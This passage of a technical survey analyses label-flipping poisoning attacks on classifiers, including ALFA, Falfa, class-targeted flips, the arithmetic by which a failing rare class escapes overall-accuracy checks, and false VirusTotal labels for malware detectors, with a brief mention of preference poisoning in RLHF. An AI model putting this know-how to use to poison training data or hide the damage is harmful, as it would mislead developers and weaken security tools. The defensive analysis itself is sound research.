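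ALFA did less damage in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which adapted it to a collection of emails protected by a filter for unusual examples. The attacker could add mislabelled emails amounting to 3% of the data, and test error rose by only 2%. The paper concludes that changing labels alone gives an attacker little power compared with changing features too. This doesn't contradict the SVM results, since the attacker had a much smaller budget and faced a defence, but it does suggest that the most dramatic figures depend on conditions that favour the attacker.

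### A faster method for neural networks

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, kept ALFA's objective but applied it to neural networks and other classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Their method, Falfa, relies on the fact that cross-entropy is linear in the label. Suppose that the original classifier gives example i a probability p_i of belonging to class 1, and the poisoned classifier gives it p′_i. For altered labels y′_i of 0 or 1, the objective reduces to minimising

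Σ y′_i (α_i − β_i), where α_i = log((1 − p′_i)/p′_i) and β_i = log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

The difference α_i − β_i is negative when the poisoned classifier is more confident in class 1 than the original was. Falfa therefore assigns label 1 to these examples and 0 to the rest, as far as the budget allows. It starts with random flips, trains a classifier on the resulting labels, solves for better labels, and repeats until the labels stop changing. It calculates the β_i only once because they never change.

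Chang and colleagues tested Falfa on ten tabular datasets with two classes each. With 10% of labels flipped, random flips lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 point, ALFA by 7.4 and Falfa by 7.6. They used an SVM for ALFA and a neural network for Falfa, so these figures reflect the classifiers as well as the attacks. Falfa's advantage is clearer in speed. On the slowest dataset it took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406, although on the quickest it took 5 seconds and ALFA only 7.

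In the same experiments, random and optimised flips affected training accuracy differently. Under random flips, accuracy on the training labels fell along with accuracy on clean test data, because no simple pattern explains random mistakes. Optimised flips are chosen to be easy to fit. On a hard dataset, accuracy on the poisoned training labels rose as the attacker flipped more of them, so a developer without clean test data might think the classifier was improving.

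### Choosing greedily

A greedy attacker repeatedly makes whichever single flip does the most damage. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) retrained the classifier with each candidate flip, kept the one that caused the most error on a validation set, and repeated the process with that flip in place. Choosing 20 labels out of 300 this way requires training the classifier at most 5,810 times, which is feasible for a small model. However, a greedy search can miss a pair of flips that do harm only in combination.

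*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) avoids retraining by attacking each training step separately. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the model's parameters the opposite way. In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, an example with features x, label y and predicted probability p contributes (p − y)x to the gradient. Flipping its label from 0 to 1 subtracts x from the gradient, and flipping it from 1 to 0 adds x, regardless of which other labels the attacker flips.

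The attacker picks a reference direction Δ and tries to make the gradient g point away from it by minimising the product Δ · g. Each flip changes this product by its own fixed amount, so the attacker can rank the flips and make those that reduce it most, as in the special case above. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this is the best choice for a single step, but it may not be the best over the whole of training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses a similar property to attack language models through the labels that record which of two answers people preferred.

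The choice of Δ determines the attack's goal. An untargeted attacker uses the gradient from the correct labels, so that training stops reducing the true loss or even increases it. A targeted attacker chooses a set of parameters and uses the direction from the current parameters to the chosen ones, which steers the model towards them. "Targeted" has several meanings, and here it refers to parameters rather than a class. An attacker could still use this method to target a class by choosing the parameters of a model that fails on that class and works normally on the others.

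A paper comparing targeted with untargeted flips on two-class image tasks reported in its May 2025 version that flipping 0.1% of labels at each training step reduced the model's accuracy by 6%. Because the attacker chooses again at every step, the share of the dataset mislabelled at some point in training can be far higher than 0.1%.

A later version focuses on untargeted attacks and extends them to ten classes of images, where the chosen flips generally did more damage than the same number of random ones. It also distinguishes how many labels the attacker can reach from how many the attacker flips. For the same number of flips, choosing from a larger pool often did more damage, because a larger pool contains more labels worth flipping.

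### Total error or one class

Most of these attacks maximise the classifier's total error, so, like other availability attacks, they show up in overall accuracy on a trusted test set. This objective also works poorly for an attacker who wants to damage a rare class. If a class makes up 1% of the test examples, misclassifying all of them adds at most one percentage point to the error, so an optimiser will usually target other classes.

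Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, rewrote the objective for individual classes. The usual goal is to maximise the sum of loss(f(x), y) over a validation set, where y is each item's true class. To attack a "victim" class v, they put v in place of y:

maximise Σ loss(f(x), v)

This sum is large when the model gives class v a low probability. They put the requirement to preserve the other classes in the inner problem, where the model trains towards the labels of the non-victim classes. The same aim is easier to see with both parts in one expression:

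maximise (loss on the source class) − λ × (loss on all other classes)

The number λ sets how much damage to the source class the attacker will give up to stay hidden. At λ = 0 the attacker ignores side effects, and at λ = −1 the expression becomes total loss again.

Zhao and Lao's attack alters features as well as labels, so it is not strictly label flipping. It modifies images of the victim class to strengthen that class's features and weaken those of the wrong class, then gives the images the wrong label. It also adds correctly labeled images of the other classes, with their own features strengthened, to preserve the model's accuracy on those classes. Zhao and Lao tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the victim class and "airplane" as the wrong label, and compared it with two plain label flipping attacks.

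| Attack | Points of truck recall lost | Largest loss in any other class |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of all poisoned images | 18.4 | 32.7 |
| Flip only the truck labels | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Alter images and truck labels | 51.1 | 5.3 |

Flipping only truck labels confined the damage to the intended class but did little damage there. This is surprising, because half of the 1,000 training images were poisoned. If the classes were equally represented, ρ was about 50%, enough to make an ideal classifier stop predicting the class. The effect was probably small because the network had already learned from clean data, and Zhao and Lao then updated it in very small steps for only 20 passes. Dahme's network, which learned from the poisoned labels throughout, failed to recognize nearly all trucks at a ρ of about 26%. Flipped labels are evidently less dangerous in a brief update to a trained model than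 in its original training.

An attacker can narrow H further, to a subpopulation, to items with a trigger (as in the label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam repeated), or to a single item. For single items, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, estimated how much each training label influenced the prediction and flipped the most influential labels until the prediction changed. They then checked whether fewer flips would have been enough.

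### What the attacker has to know and control

The stronger attacks assume a great deal of access.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing about the model | Some training labels |
| Source-to-target flips | Which examples belong to the source class | Some labels in that class |
| ALFA and its 2015 successors | The learning algorithm and all the training data | Any labels, up to the budget |
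| Falfa | The model's architecture and all the training data | Any labels, up to the budget |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's greedy attack | The model's parameters and gradients at every step | Labels in part of each batch, during training |
| Zhao and Lao's class-oriented attack | The learning algorithm, its settings and the clean training data | Images and labels added to the training set |

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge to find the worst damage that flips could do, and left attackers with less knowledge to later work. They mention two realistic openings for an attacker, PDFRate, an online malware detector that asked users to confirm its verdicts, and spam filters that learn from users' reports. But a user of either service controls only the labels on their own submissions, whereas ALFA chooses from the whole training set. An insider with access to the label files comes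 closer to what ALFA and Falfa require.

The greedy attack is the hardest to carry out as described, because the attacker has to read the model's state and rewrite labels during training. A participant in federated learning might manage this, since the server regularly sends out the current model, but an attacker who edits a stored dataset once could not.

Attackers can make up for some missing knowledge by using a substitute model of their own to choose which labels to flip. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a 2017 attack that chose flips by gradient methods and worked against several kinds of linear model that the attacker could not inspect. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest a similar substitute for their attack, trained on whatever data the attacker controls, but they expect the attack to do less damage this way.

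Source-to-target flips don't require access to the model's parameters or other people's training data. The spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" only had to know which messages were theirs.

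## Why overall accuracy hardly moves when one class fails

An attacker needs little knowledge to relabel one class as another, and the damage is hard to see in overall accuracy, which Dahme calls the most commonly deployed safeguard. Overall accuracy counts every test item equally, so a class with few test items has little effect on it. A classifier that has learned to favour the target class also usually recognises more of that class's own items, which offsets part of the loss.

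### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

Suppose that a test set has N items, that N_k of them belong to class k, and that the classifier gets C_k of those right. The class share π_k is N_k / N and the class recall R_k is C_k / N_k. Multiplying the two gives C_k / N, the correct items of class k as a fraction of the whole test set. Adding these up over all K classes gives overall accuracy:

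accuracy = π_1 R_1 + π_2 R_2 + … + π_K R_K

Opitz (2024) starts from the same definitions in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* and describes accuracy as strictly tied to the class shares of a particular dataset. According to scikit-learn's documentation for `sklearn.metrics.recall_score`, recall weighted by class size equals accuracy.

If a developer tests a clean and a poisoned classifier on the same items, the shares stay fixed and only the recalls change:

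change in accuracy = Σ π_k × (change in R_k)

Take a test set of 10,000 items in which one class has 200. A clean classifier with 90% recall on that class gets 180 of them right. If an attack cuts the recall to 10%, the classifier gets only 20 right. That is 160 more errors in 10,000 items, so accuracy falls by 1.6 points. The formula gives the same answer, since 2% of 80 points is 1.6. The same collapse in classes of other sizes would cost:

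| Class share (π) | Test items in the class | Accuracy lost when recall falls from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 40 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8 points |
| 2% | 200 | 1.6 points |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.4 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.08 points |

A class can't lose more recall than it had. So if no other class gets worse, accuracy falls by at most the class's original recall times its share of the test set, and never by more than that share. A developer who investigates only drops of more than two percentage points would miss the total failure of any class that makes up less than 2% of the test set.

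The formula for the change assumes that the class shares stay the same. If they don't, accuracy can change even when the classifier doesn't. *AntiFLipper* includes an example from federated learning with 20 participants, all honest. Each participant reported how accurately the shared model predicted its local labels, and the server excluded participants with low scores. But the participants held very different mixes of classes, and those with many hard items reported low accuracy. On average the server excluded 18.3 of the 20, and the model's final accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 57.6% without screening. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless the test items are the same.

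### What the target class gains

When flipped labels raise the threshold for predicting the source class, the classifier predicts the target class for some items it would otherwise have assigned to the source class. Some of those items belong to the target class, so the classifier now gets them right.

In the earlier example, a spam filter could not tell apart a group of 100 emails, 80 of them spam. Once the filter stops flagging the group, it misses 80 spam messages but correctly passes 20 legitimate ones that it used to block, so it makes 60 more errors overall. If the group had held 55 spam messages, the filter would make only 10 more errors. In general, moving n similar items to the target class adds (2η − 1)n errors, where η is the fraction that belongs to the source class. The threshold starts at 1/2, so the first groups to switch have an η just above 1/2. Misclassifying them barely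 reduces accuracy, which makes the early damage the hardest to detect from overall accuracy.

The earlier bell curve example, with two equally common classes and an ideal classifier, shows how large this effect can be.

| Overlap | ρ | Change in source recall | Change in target recall | Accuracy change from source class alone | Actual accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (d = 1) | 0.3 | −35.3 | +23.0 | −17.6 | −6.1 |
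| Heavy (d = 1) | 0.5 | −69.1 | +30.9 | −34.6 | −19.1 |
| Slight (d = 4) | 0.5 | −97.7 | +2.3 | −48.9 | −47.7 |

Higher recall on the target class can offset some of the accuracy lost on the source class, by at most the target class's share of the test set multiplied by the recall it lacked before the attack. With heavy overlap and ρ = 0.3, the source class loses half of its recall while accuracy falls by only 6.1 points, even though the class makes up half of the test set. With slight overlap, the clean classifier already recognised 97.7% of the target class, so there is little room for an offset and a total failure on the source class is almost fully visible in the accuracy.

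If the target class is large, a small improvement in its recall can offset much of the loss in overall accuracy. Suppose the 200 items in the earlier example are relabelled as a class with 8,000 test items. Each percentage point gained in that class's recall adds 80 correct predictions.

| Class | Test items | Correct before | Correct after, no gain | Correct after, with gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
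| Source | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| Target | 8,000 | 7,600 | 7,600 | 7,760 |
| All others | 1,800 | 1,620 | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| Overall accuracy | 10,000 | 94.0% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

In this example, a two-point rise in the target class's recall, from 95% to 97%, offsets an 80-point fall in the source class's recall, so overall accuracy stays the same. An ideal classifier could not gain this much, because every group of items it stops labelling as the source class contains more source items than target items. A real classifier could, but only if it had mistaken at least 160 target items for the source class before the attack, nearly as many as the 180 source items it recognised.

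### Dogs relabelled as cats

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) shows both effects together in an early federated learning experiment. The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images split equally among ten classes. The researchers divided the 50,000 training images at random among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, five participants trained the current model on their own images, and a server averaged the resulting models. Malicious participants relabelled all their dog images as cats but otherwise followed the procedure. Because the images were spread evenly, the malicious share of the participants was roughly equal to ρ. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

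| Malicious participants | Points of dog recall lost | Accuracy cost if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 6.9 |

(The last column is the recall loss multiplied by the class share of 10%.)

With 40% of participants malicious, the model's dog recall fell from 69.2% to zero, but its accuracy fell only 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%. The loss of dog recall alone should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, so gains in other classes must have offset about 3 points. If all of those gains came from cats, cat recall must have risen by about 30 points. That is plausible, because a model that never predicts "dog" can't mistake a cat for a dog. Some of the gain may also have come from other animals that the clean model had mistaken for dogs.

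Tolpegin and colleagues also measured the changes class by class for six pairs of classes, three in CIFAR-10 and three in the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. They apparently used their default of 10% malicious participants, although the source class losses differ a little from those they give elsewhere for that setting. The table adds how many of the 1,000 test images in the source class a clean model mistook for the target class, and what fraction of the source class's loss the target class made up.

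| Relabelling | Clean mistakes, source as target | Source recall | Target recall | Other eight classes, total | Loss made up by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane as bird | 16 | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 | 25% |
| Automobile as truck | 56 | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 | 37% |
| Dog as cat | 200 | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 | 49% |
| Trouser as dress | 18 | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 | 11% |
| Coat as shirt | 51 | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 | 24% |
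| Shirt as T-shirt | 118 | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 | 29% |

The target class gained recall in all six cases, and the other classes barely changed. For dogs and cats, the three changes together lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. In both collections, the target class's gain offset more of the loss when the clean model confused the pair more often, as the bell curve example suggests. However, this pattern is based on only six pairs, and the recall changes varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.45 points.

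An attacker who wants the smallest possible drop in accuracy should therefore choose a target class that the model already confuses with the source class, but that choice doesn't necessarily do the most damage. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of participants malicious, relabelling airplanes as birds reduced source recall by 73 points, while relabelling dogs as cats reduced it by 69.2 points, even though airplanes and birds were the pair that the clean model confused least often.

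The damage also depended on when the developer measured it. If the attackers stopped after the first 75 rounds, the model recovered almost completely. If they began after round 75, the source class's recall in each round depended on how many of the five participants were attackers. Dog recall averaged 57.5% when at least one attacker took part in the final round and 73.1% when none did. By itself, that 15.6-point gap in dog recall changes overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, which a developer could easily mistake for normal variation between rounds.

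Tolpegin and colleagues point out that the attack becomes much stealthier in datasets with 100 or more classes, such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They did not test this, but it follows from the formula. If 100 classes are equally common, the total failure of one lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if accuracy on the other classes doesn't improve.

### Circles relabelled as donuts

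In a more recent experiment, the other classes had almost no room to improve. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a network on simple sketches in ten classes, then had ten participants continue the training, each on their own sketches. The participants could adjust only the network's final layer. Malicious participants relabelled all their circles as donuts. Circles made up 500 of the 5,000 test images.

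| Malicious participants | Circle labels flipped (ρ) | Circles classed as donuts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

When every participant was malicious, overall accuracy fell by 9.70 points. Perifanis and Pavlidis calculated that losing 97.8% of a class that makes up 10% of the test images should lower it by 9.78 points, so almost the whole loss was visible. The other nine classes had little room to improve, because the clean network had misclassified only 2.4% of all test images. A weaker classifier can hide an attack better because its other classes have more room to improve. In the experiment with dogs and cats, the clean model had misclassified more than a fifth of the images.

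Three malicious participants did more damage than five, because the three happened to hold 64.3% of the circles and the five only 21.4%. Even at 64.3%, where an ideal classifier would have stopped predicting circles, the network misclassified only about one in eight circles. The attack's success rate was still rising slowly when training ended after 50 rounds. The network had first been trained on clean data and could change only its last layer, which probably slowed the attack. The test may also have understated the damage, because 403 of the 500 test circles were among the images used to train the original network.

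### Trucks relabelled as cars

In Dahme's experiment with vehicle recordings, flipping 48 truck labels made the network classify nearly all test trucks as cars without changing its overall accuracy. Both results are averages over three training runs.

| Truck labels flipped | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classed as cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
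| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme attributes this to the small number of trucks. If a class makes up a fraction β of the data, its complete failure can lower accuracy by at most β, so checks on overall accuracy cannot reliably catch attacks on rare classes. The argument is sound, but it explains a small fall in accuracy, and Dahme observed no fall.

Trucks made up 2.7% of the clips. If the clean network recognised nearly all of them, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme estimates 2.9 points, using a rounded share of 3%, and says this is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the paper doesn't report that variation.

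One possible explanation is that the clean network was already bad at recognising trucks. Dahme doesn't give its truck recall. The clean success rate of about 0% means only that the network almost never called a truck a car, and it could still have called many of them buses or trams. Its overall accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, the share of clips that were cars, and the clean network scored only 3.2 points more. If the clean network recognised every car, it got only about a fifth of all the other vehicles right. If it missed some cars, it did better on the other vehicles. If it was already failing on trucks, overall accuracy hid that failure even before the attack.

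Another explanation is that the network got better at recognising cars. Because cars are so common, a rise of about 3 points in car recall would have made up for the misclassified trucks. The flipped labels could have produced this rise if the clean network had often mistaken cars for trucks.

Chance may also have played a part, because the test set was small. The reported success rates fit 39 trucks in the test set, since 95.7% is 112 successes out of 117 over three runs. Each truck would then change the success rate of a single run by 2.6 points. The whole test set would have had about 1,440 clips, and sampling error alone could obscure a change of one or two points in accuracy. A confusion matrix for the clean and poisoned networks would show which explanation is right.

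Dahme also tried to create a backdoor by stamping a small white square onto the spectrogram images of the poisoned truck recordings. The network classed 94.87% of trucks as cars whether or not the square was present, so the trigger made no difference. Dahme concludes that too few clean truck recordings remained for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. However, about 134 of the 182 training trucks still had the right label, so the network would have to be surprisingly fragile for this explanation to hold. Dahme tested only one small network design and acknowledges that the low number of trucks partly explains the high success rate.

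Dahme defines β as the class's share of the training examples, but the bound on the fall in accuracy should use π, the class's share of the test set. The two are the same only if the test set has the same mix of classes as the training set. If Dahme had tested on equal numbers of all six vehicle types, trucks would have made up 16.7% of the test set, and the same failure could have lowered accuracy by up to 16 points. Opitz shows that the unweighted average of the class recalls is the accuracy the classifier would have on such a balanced test set.

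Dahme also says that the bound holds for any attack method, but it covers only the errors in the attacked class. If the flips harm other classes too, accuracy can fall by more than π. Zhao and Lao's cruder attack on CIFAR-10, for example, did more damage to another class than to the trucks that it was meant to harm. The full limit on the fall in accuracy is

π_s R_s + Σ π_k × (recall lost by class k)

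where s is the source class, R_s is its recall before the attack, and the sum covers every other class that got worse.

With those corrections, the argument applies to any kind of data. Dahme suggests that systems using thermal cameras, radar and radio monitoring are exposed in the same way, because pedestrians, cyclists and small drones are rare in their data. The arithmetic supports this wherever those classes are also rare in the test set, but Dahme did not test how easily label flips would make them fail in these systems. Because a rare class can fail with little change in overall accuracy, Dahme proposes protecting the labels by hashing and signing the files that hold them.

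### When accuracy does reveal an attack

Overall accuracy hardly changes when one class fails if that class is a small part of the test set and the damage stays mostly within it. A class can be a small part of the test set because it is rare or because there are many classes. The failure is even harder to see when the class overlaps with the target class. Accuracy is a much better warning when the source class is common or the flips harm many classes, provided that the test labels can be trusted.

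Detection systems tested on equal numbers of benign and malicious items meet the first of these conditions for a visible attack. Nassiri and colleagues used balanced data, so the damage to TabICL at their highest flip rate was visible in its accuracy of 88.2%. When half of the test items are in the source class, each point of recall lost in that class lowers accuracy by half a point, less any gain in the benign class. If malicious traffic had made up only 1% of the test set, the same loss of recall would have lowered accuracy by less than a quarter of a point.

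*AntiFLipper* shows how visible an attack becomes when it affects every class. Malicious participants swapped labels between pairs of image classes, so that each of the ten classes was both a source and a target. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the server averages everyone's updates and when it tries to identify and exclude the attackers.

| Malicious participants | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy with the defence |
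|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 61.0% | 72.4% |
| 40% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

On MNIST, the 40% attack cut accuracy to about 50%, compared with 98.7% when the server excluded the attackers. A drop that large is easy to notice. It is also larger than we would expect for an ideal classifier, since equal flip rates in both directions should cancel out when they are below 50%.

When attackers swapped fewer labels in the same experiments, accuracy stayed high because the attack did little harm. With the malicious 40% of participants swapping only half of their labels, the undefended model scored 71.9% and gave the swapped label to just 5.0% of test images. Steady accuracy can therefore mean that an attack failed or that it succeeded in a class too small to noticeably change the score, and a developer can't tell which from accuracy alone.

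Which flips researchers test therefore affects how visible label flipping appears. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* concludes that label flipping shows up in standard scores and that backdoors are stealthier. But its flips were random and spread across all ten classes, so the accuracy losses from each class added up, whereas Tolpegin and colleagues confined their flips to a single class.

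## Mislabelled malware

A malware detector can easily fail on one class of files without anyone noticing. Malicious files are a small minority of what a detector in use scans, so errors on them have little effect on its overall accuracy. Most developers also take their training labels from antivirus products, which anyone can send files to.

### How antivirus engines label the training data

Training a malware detector takes far more labelled files than analysts can examine by hand. The usual source of labels is VirusTotal, a website that runs each submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines and stores their verdicts. It works with 71 outside security providers, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025). VirusTotal does not combine the verdicts into one label, so most researchers choose a threshold and count a file as malware if at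 least that many engines flag it.

The choice of threshold changes the labels. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends a threshold of four. An app that five engines flag is malware under that rule but benign under a threshold of eight. *Maat* (2020) compared several rules on hand-labelled Android apps. On recent apps, thresholds of three or four gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one or a rule requiring half of the engines to agree. The rules' accuracy also fluctuated within four months.

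Labelling programs can agree on a malware family and still be wrong. For *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps and took each one's family from analysts' published reports. They also ran two programs that work out the family from VirusTotal results. For 25.38% of the apps to which both programs assigned a family, the programs agreed with each other but not with the analysts. Classifiers trained on the analysts' labels were more than 96% accurate, while those trained on antivirus-derived labels were only about 60% accurate. No attacker caused these labelling errors, and they concern an app's family, not whether it is malicious.

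Wrong labels spread because researchers reuse datasets. EMBER, a widely used collection of data on Windows files, takes its labels from VirusTotal. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three detectors trained or tested on it. If an attacker gets a file mislabelled before a dataset's builders collect it, every model later trained on the dataset learns from the error. A test set from the same source can repeat the error and hide it.

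### The VirusTotal case

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, records a real incident of this kind in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples of it to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. They all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting program to turn one original file into many variants.

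Most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as that ransomware family. According to MITRE's account, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, the variants poisoned the data that machine learning models use to identify the family.

"Ransomware" is arguably the wrong label for a file that can't run, because such a file can't lock anyone's data. The submitter got vendors to apply that label without access to any training set. However, MITRE lists the actor as unknown, cites no references and gives no measurements of any model before and after the incident. The case is good evidence that someone can influence vendors' labels by submitting files in bulk, but it does not establish that any detector became worse.

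### Benign apps labelled as malware

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) tested how an outsider could obtain false labels and how they would affect a detector. Many antivirus engines recognise malware by looking for pieces of known malicious files. The researchers added such pieces to benign Android apps without making the apps harmful or changing the features that common detectors measure. For a detector trained on those features, the result is a label flip from benign to malicious.

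They sent 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Every one was flagged, by an average of 13 of the 62 engines. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding anything. Thirteen detections is well above the usual threshold of four. Requiring half of the engines to agree would have kept the altered apps labelled as benign, but *Maat* found that rule less accurate.

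To avoid contaminating other people's datasets, Lan and colleagues asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack on their own data. They used about 40,000 apps, half benign and half malicious, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits. They tested three sets of features:

- Drebin records an app's permissions, its calls to system functions and the network addresses it contains.
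- MaMaDroid records how likely one kind of system call is to follow another.
- MalScan records which functions are most central in the network of calls within the app.

They used Drebin's features with a linear SVM, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees, which are decision trees trained in sequence, each to correct the errors of those before it. They used the other two feature sets with random forests.

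The paper describes its poisoning rates as percentages of the benign training apps, but its app counts (1,643 at 5%, for example) fit percentages of the whole training set. Because only half of that set is benign, ρ is about twice the stated rate, or 10% at a dataset flip rate of 5%. The table gives the average detection rate, in percent, at each dataset flip rate.

| Features and model | False alarm rate | No flips | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
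|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 0.1% | 60.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 48.1 | 39.7 | 23.4 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 0.1% | 85.2 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| Drebin, neural network | 0.1% | 54.9 | 43.3 | 29.2 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 0.1% | 60.0 | 56.4 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 50.1 | 40.8 |
| MalScan, random forest | 0.1% | 67.8 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
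| Drebin, linear SVM | 1% | 92.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 57.3 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 1% | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| Drebin, neural network | 1% | 90.3 | 88.3 | 85.7 | 77.7 | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 1% | 85.8 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| MalScan, random forest | 1% | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 81.6 |

The results at a 0.1% false alarm rate are noisy. The test set held only about 4,000 benign apps, so the threshold depended on the four or so with the highest scores. With no flips, the neural network's detection rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across the ten splits. At a dataset flip rate of 1%, every model's drop in detection rate was smaller than its normal variation between splits. At a flip rate of 5%, the neural network's detection rate fell by 40 points, which is far too much for that variation to explain.

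A smaller experiment with 1,000 apps gave a more dramatic but even less reliable result. Flipping eight labels cut the neural network's detection rate at a 0.1% false alarm rate from 66.8% to 46.4%, with standard deviations above 25 points. The test set had only 100 benign apps, so a 0.1% false alarm rate allows no false alarms, and a single benign app can set the threshold.

### Why false malware labels lower the detection rate

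Labelling more apps as malware makes a detector catch less of it because the developers raise the alarm threshold to keep false alarms down. If they left the threshold alone, the detector would probably flag more apps, both malicious and benign.

Suppose a detector scores apps from 0 to 1 and its developers accept one false alarm per 1,000 benign apps. Before the attack, a threshold of 0.80 achieves this and catches 85% of malware. After the detector trains on benign apps mislabelled as malware, ten in every 1,000 benign apps score above 0.80. To return to one false alarm per 1,000, the developers raise the threshold to 0.95, and the detector now misses any malicious app that scores between 0.80 and 0.95.

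An ideal classifier would lose no detections this way, because random flips within one class leave the apps' ranking unchanged. Real models can memorise individual flips, which pushes some benign apps above malicious ones. This probably explains why the neural network, which made 5,000 passes through the training data, did so badly.

Label flipping causes more false alarms when developers keep the detection rate fixed. Lan and colleagues measured this with Drebin's features and a detection rate of 95%. Flipping 5% of the labels raised the neural network's false alarm rate from 2.1% to 6.9% and the boosted trees' from 0.6% to 1.0%. Flipping 20% raised the rates to 13.9% and 3.0%.

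### The same failure when malware is rare

Suppose that the neural network scans 100,000 files, of which 1% are malware, with its threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If its detection rates are the same as in the experiment, the results are:

| | No flips | 5% of training labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 54.9% | 14.7% |
| Malicious files caught | 549 | 147 |
| Malicious files missed | 451 | 853 |
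| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.45% | 99.05% |

After poisoning, the detector misses almost twice as much malware, but its accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Malware is 1% of the samples, so a 40.2-point drop in the malware detection rate lowers overall accuracy by a hundredth of that. The poisoned detector is barely more accurate than a program that never flags anything, which would score 99%.

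On test data that is half malware, as in the experiment, the same detection rates would lower overall accuracy from 77.4% to 57.3%, which a developer would notice. In real traffic, the damage would be easier to see in precision than in accuracy, because the share of flagged files that are malware would fall from 85% to 60%.

### Making a detector reject one app

An attacker might instead want a detector to flag a particular benign app, to damage a competitor or censor a program. Lan and colleagues tested this on TikTok by adding slightly different copies of the app to the training data, all labelled as malware. This is label flipping only in Jagielski and colleagues' broader sense, which includes adding mislabelled examples. Five copies made up 0.015% of the training data. The table gives the attack success rate, here the percentage of runs in which the detector flagged the real TikTok app.

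| Features and model | 5 copies, 0.1% false alarms | 100 copies, 0.1% false alarms | 5 copies, 1% false alarms | 100 copies, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Drebin, neural network | 60 | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MalScan, random forest | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

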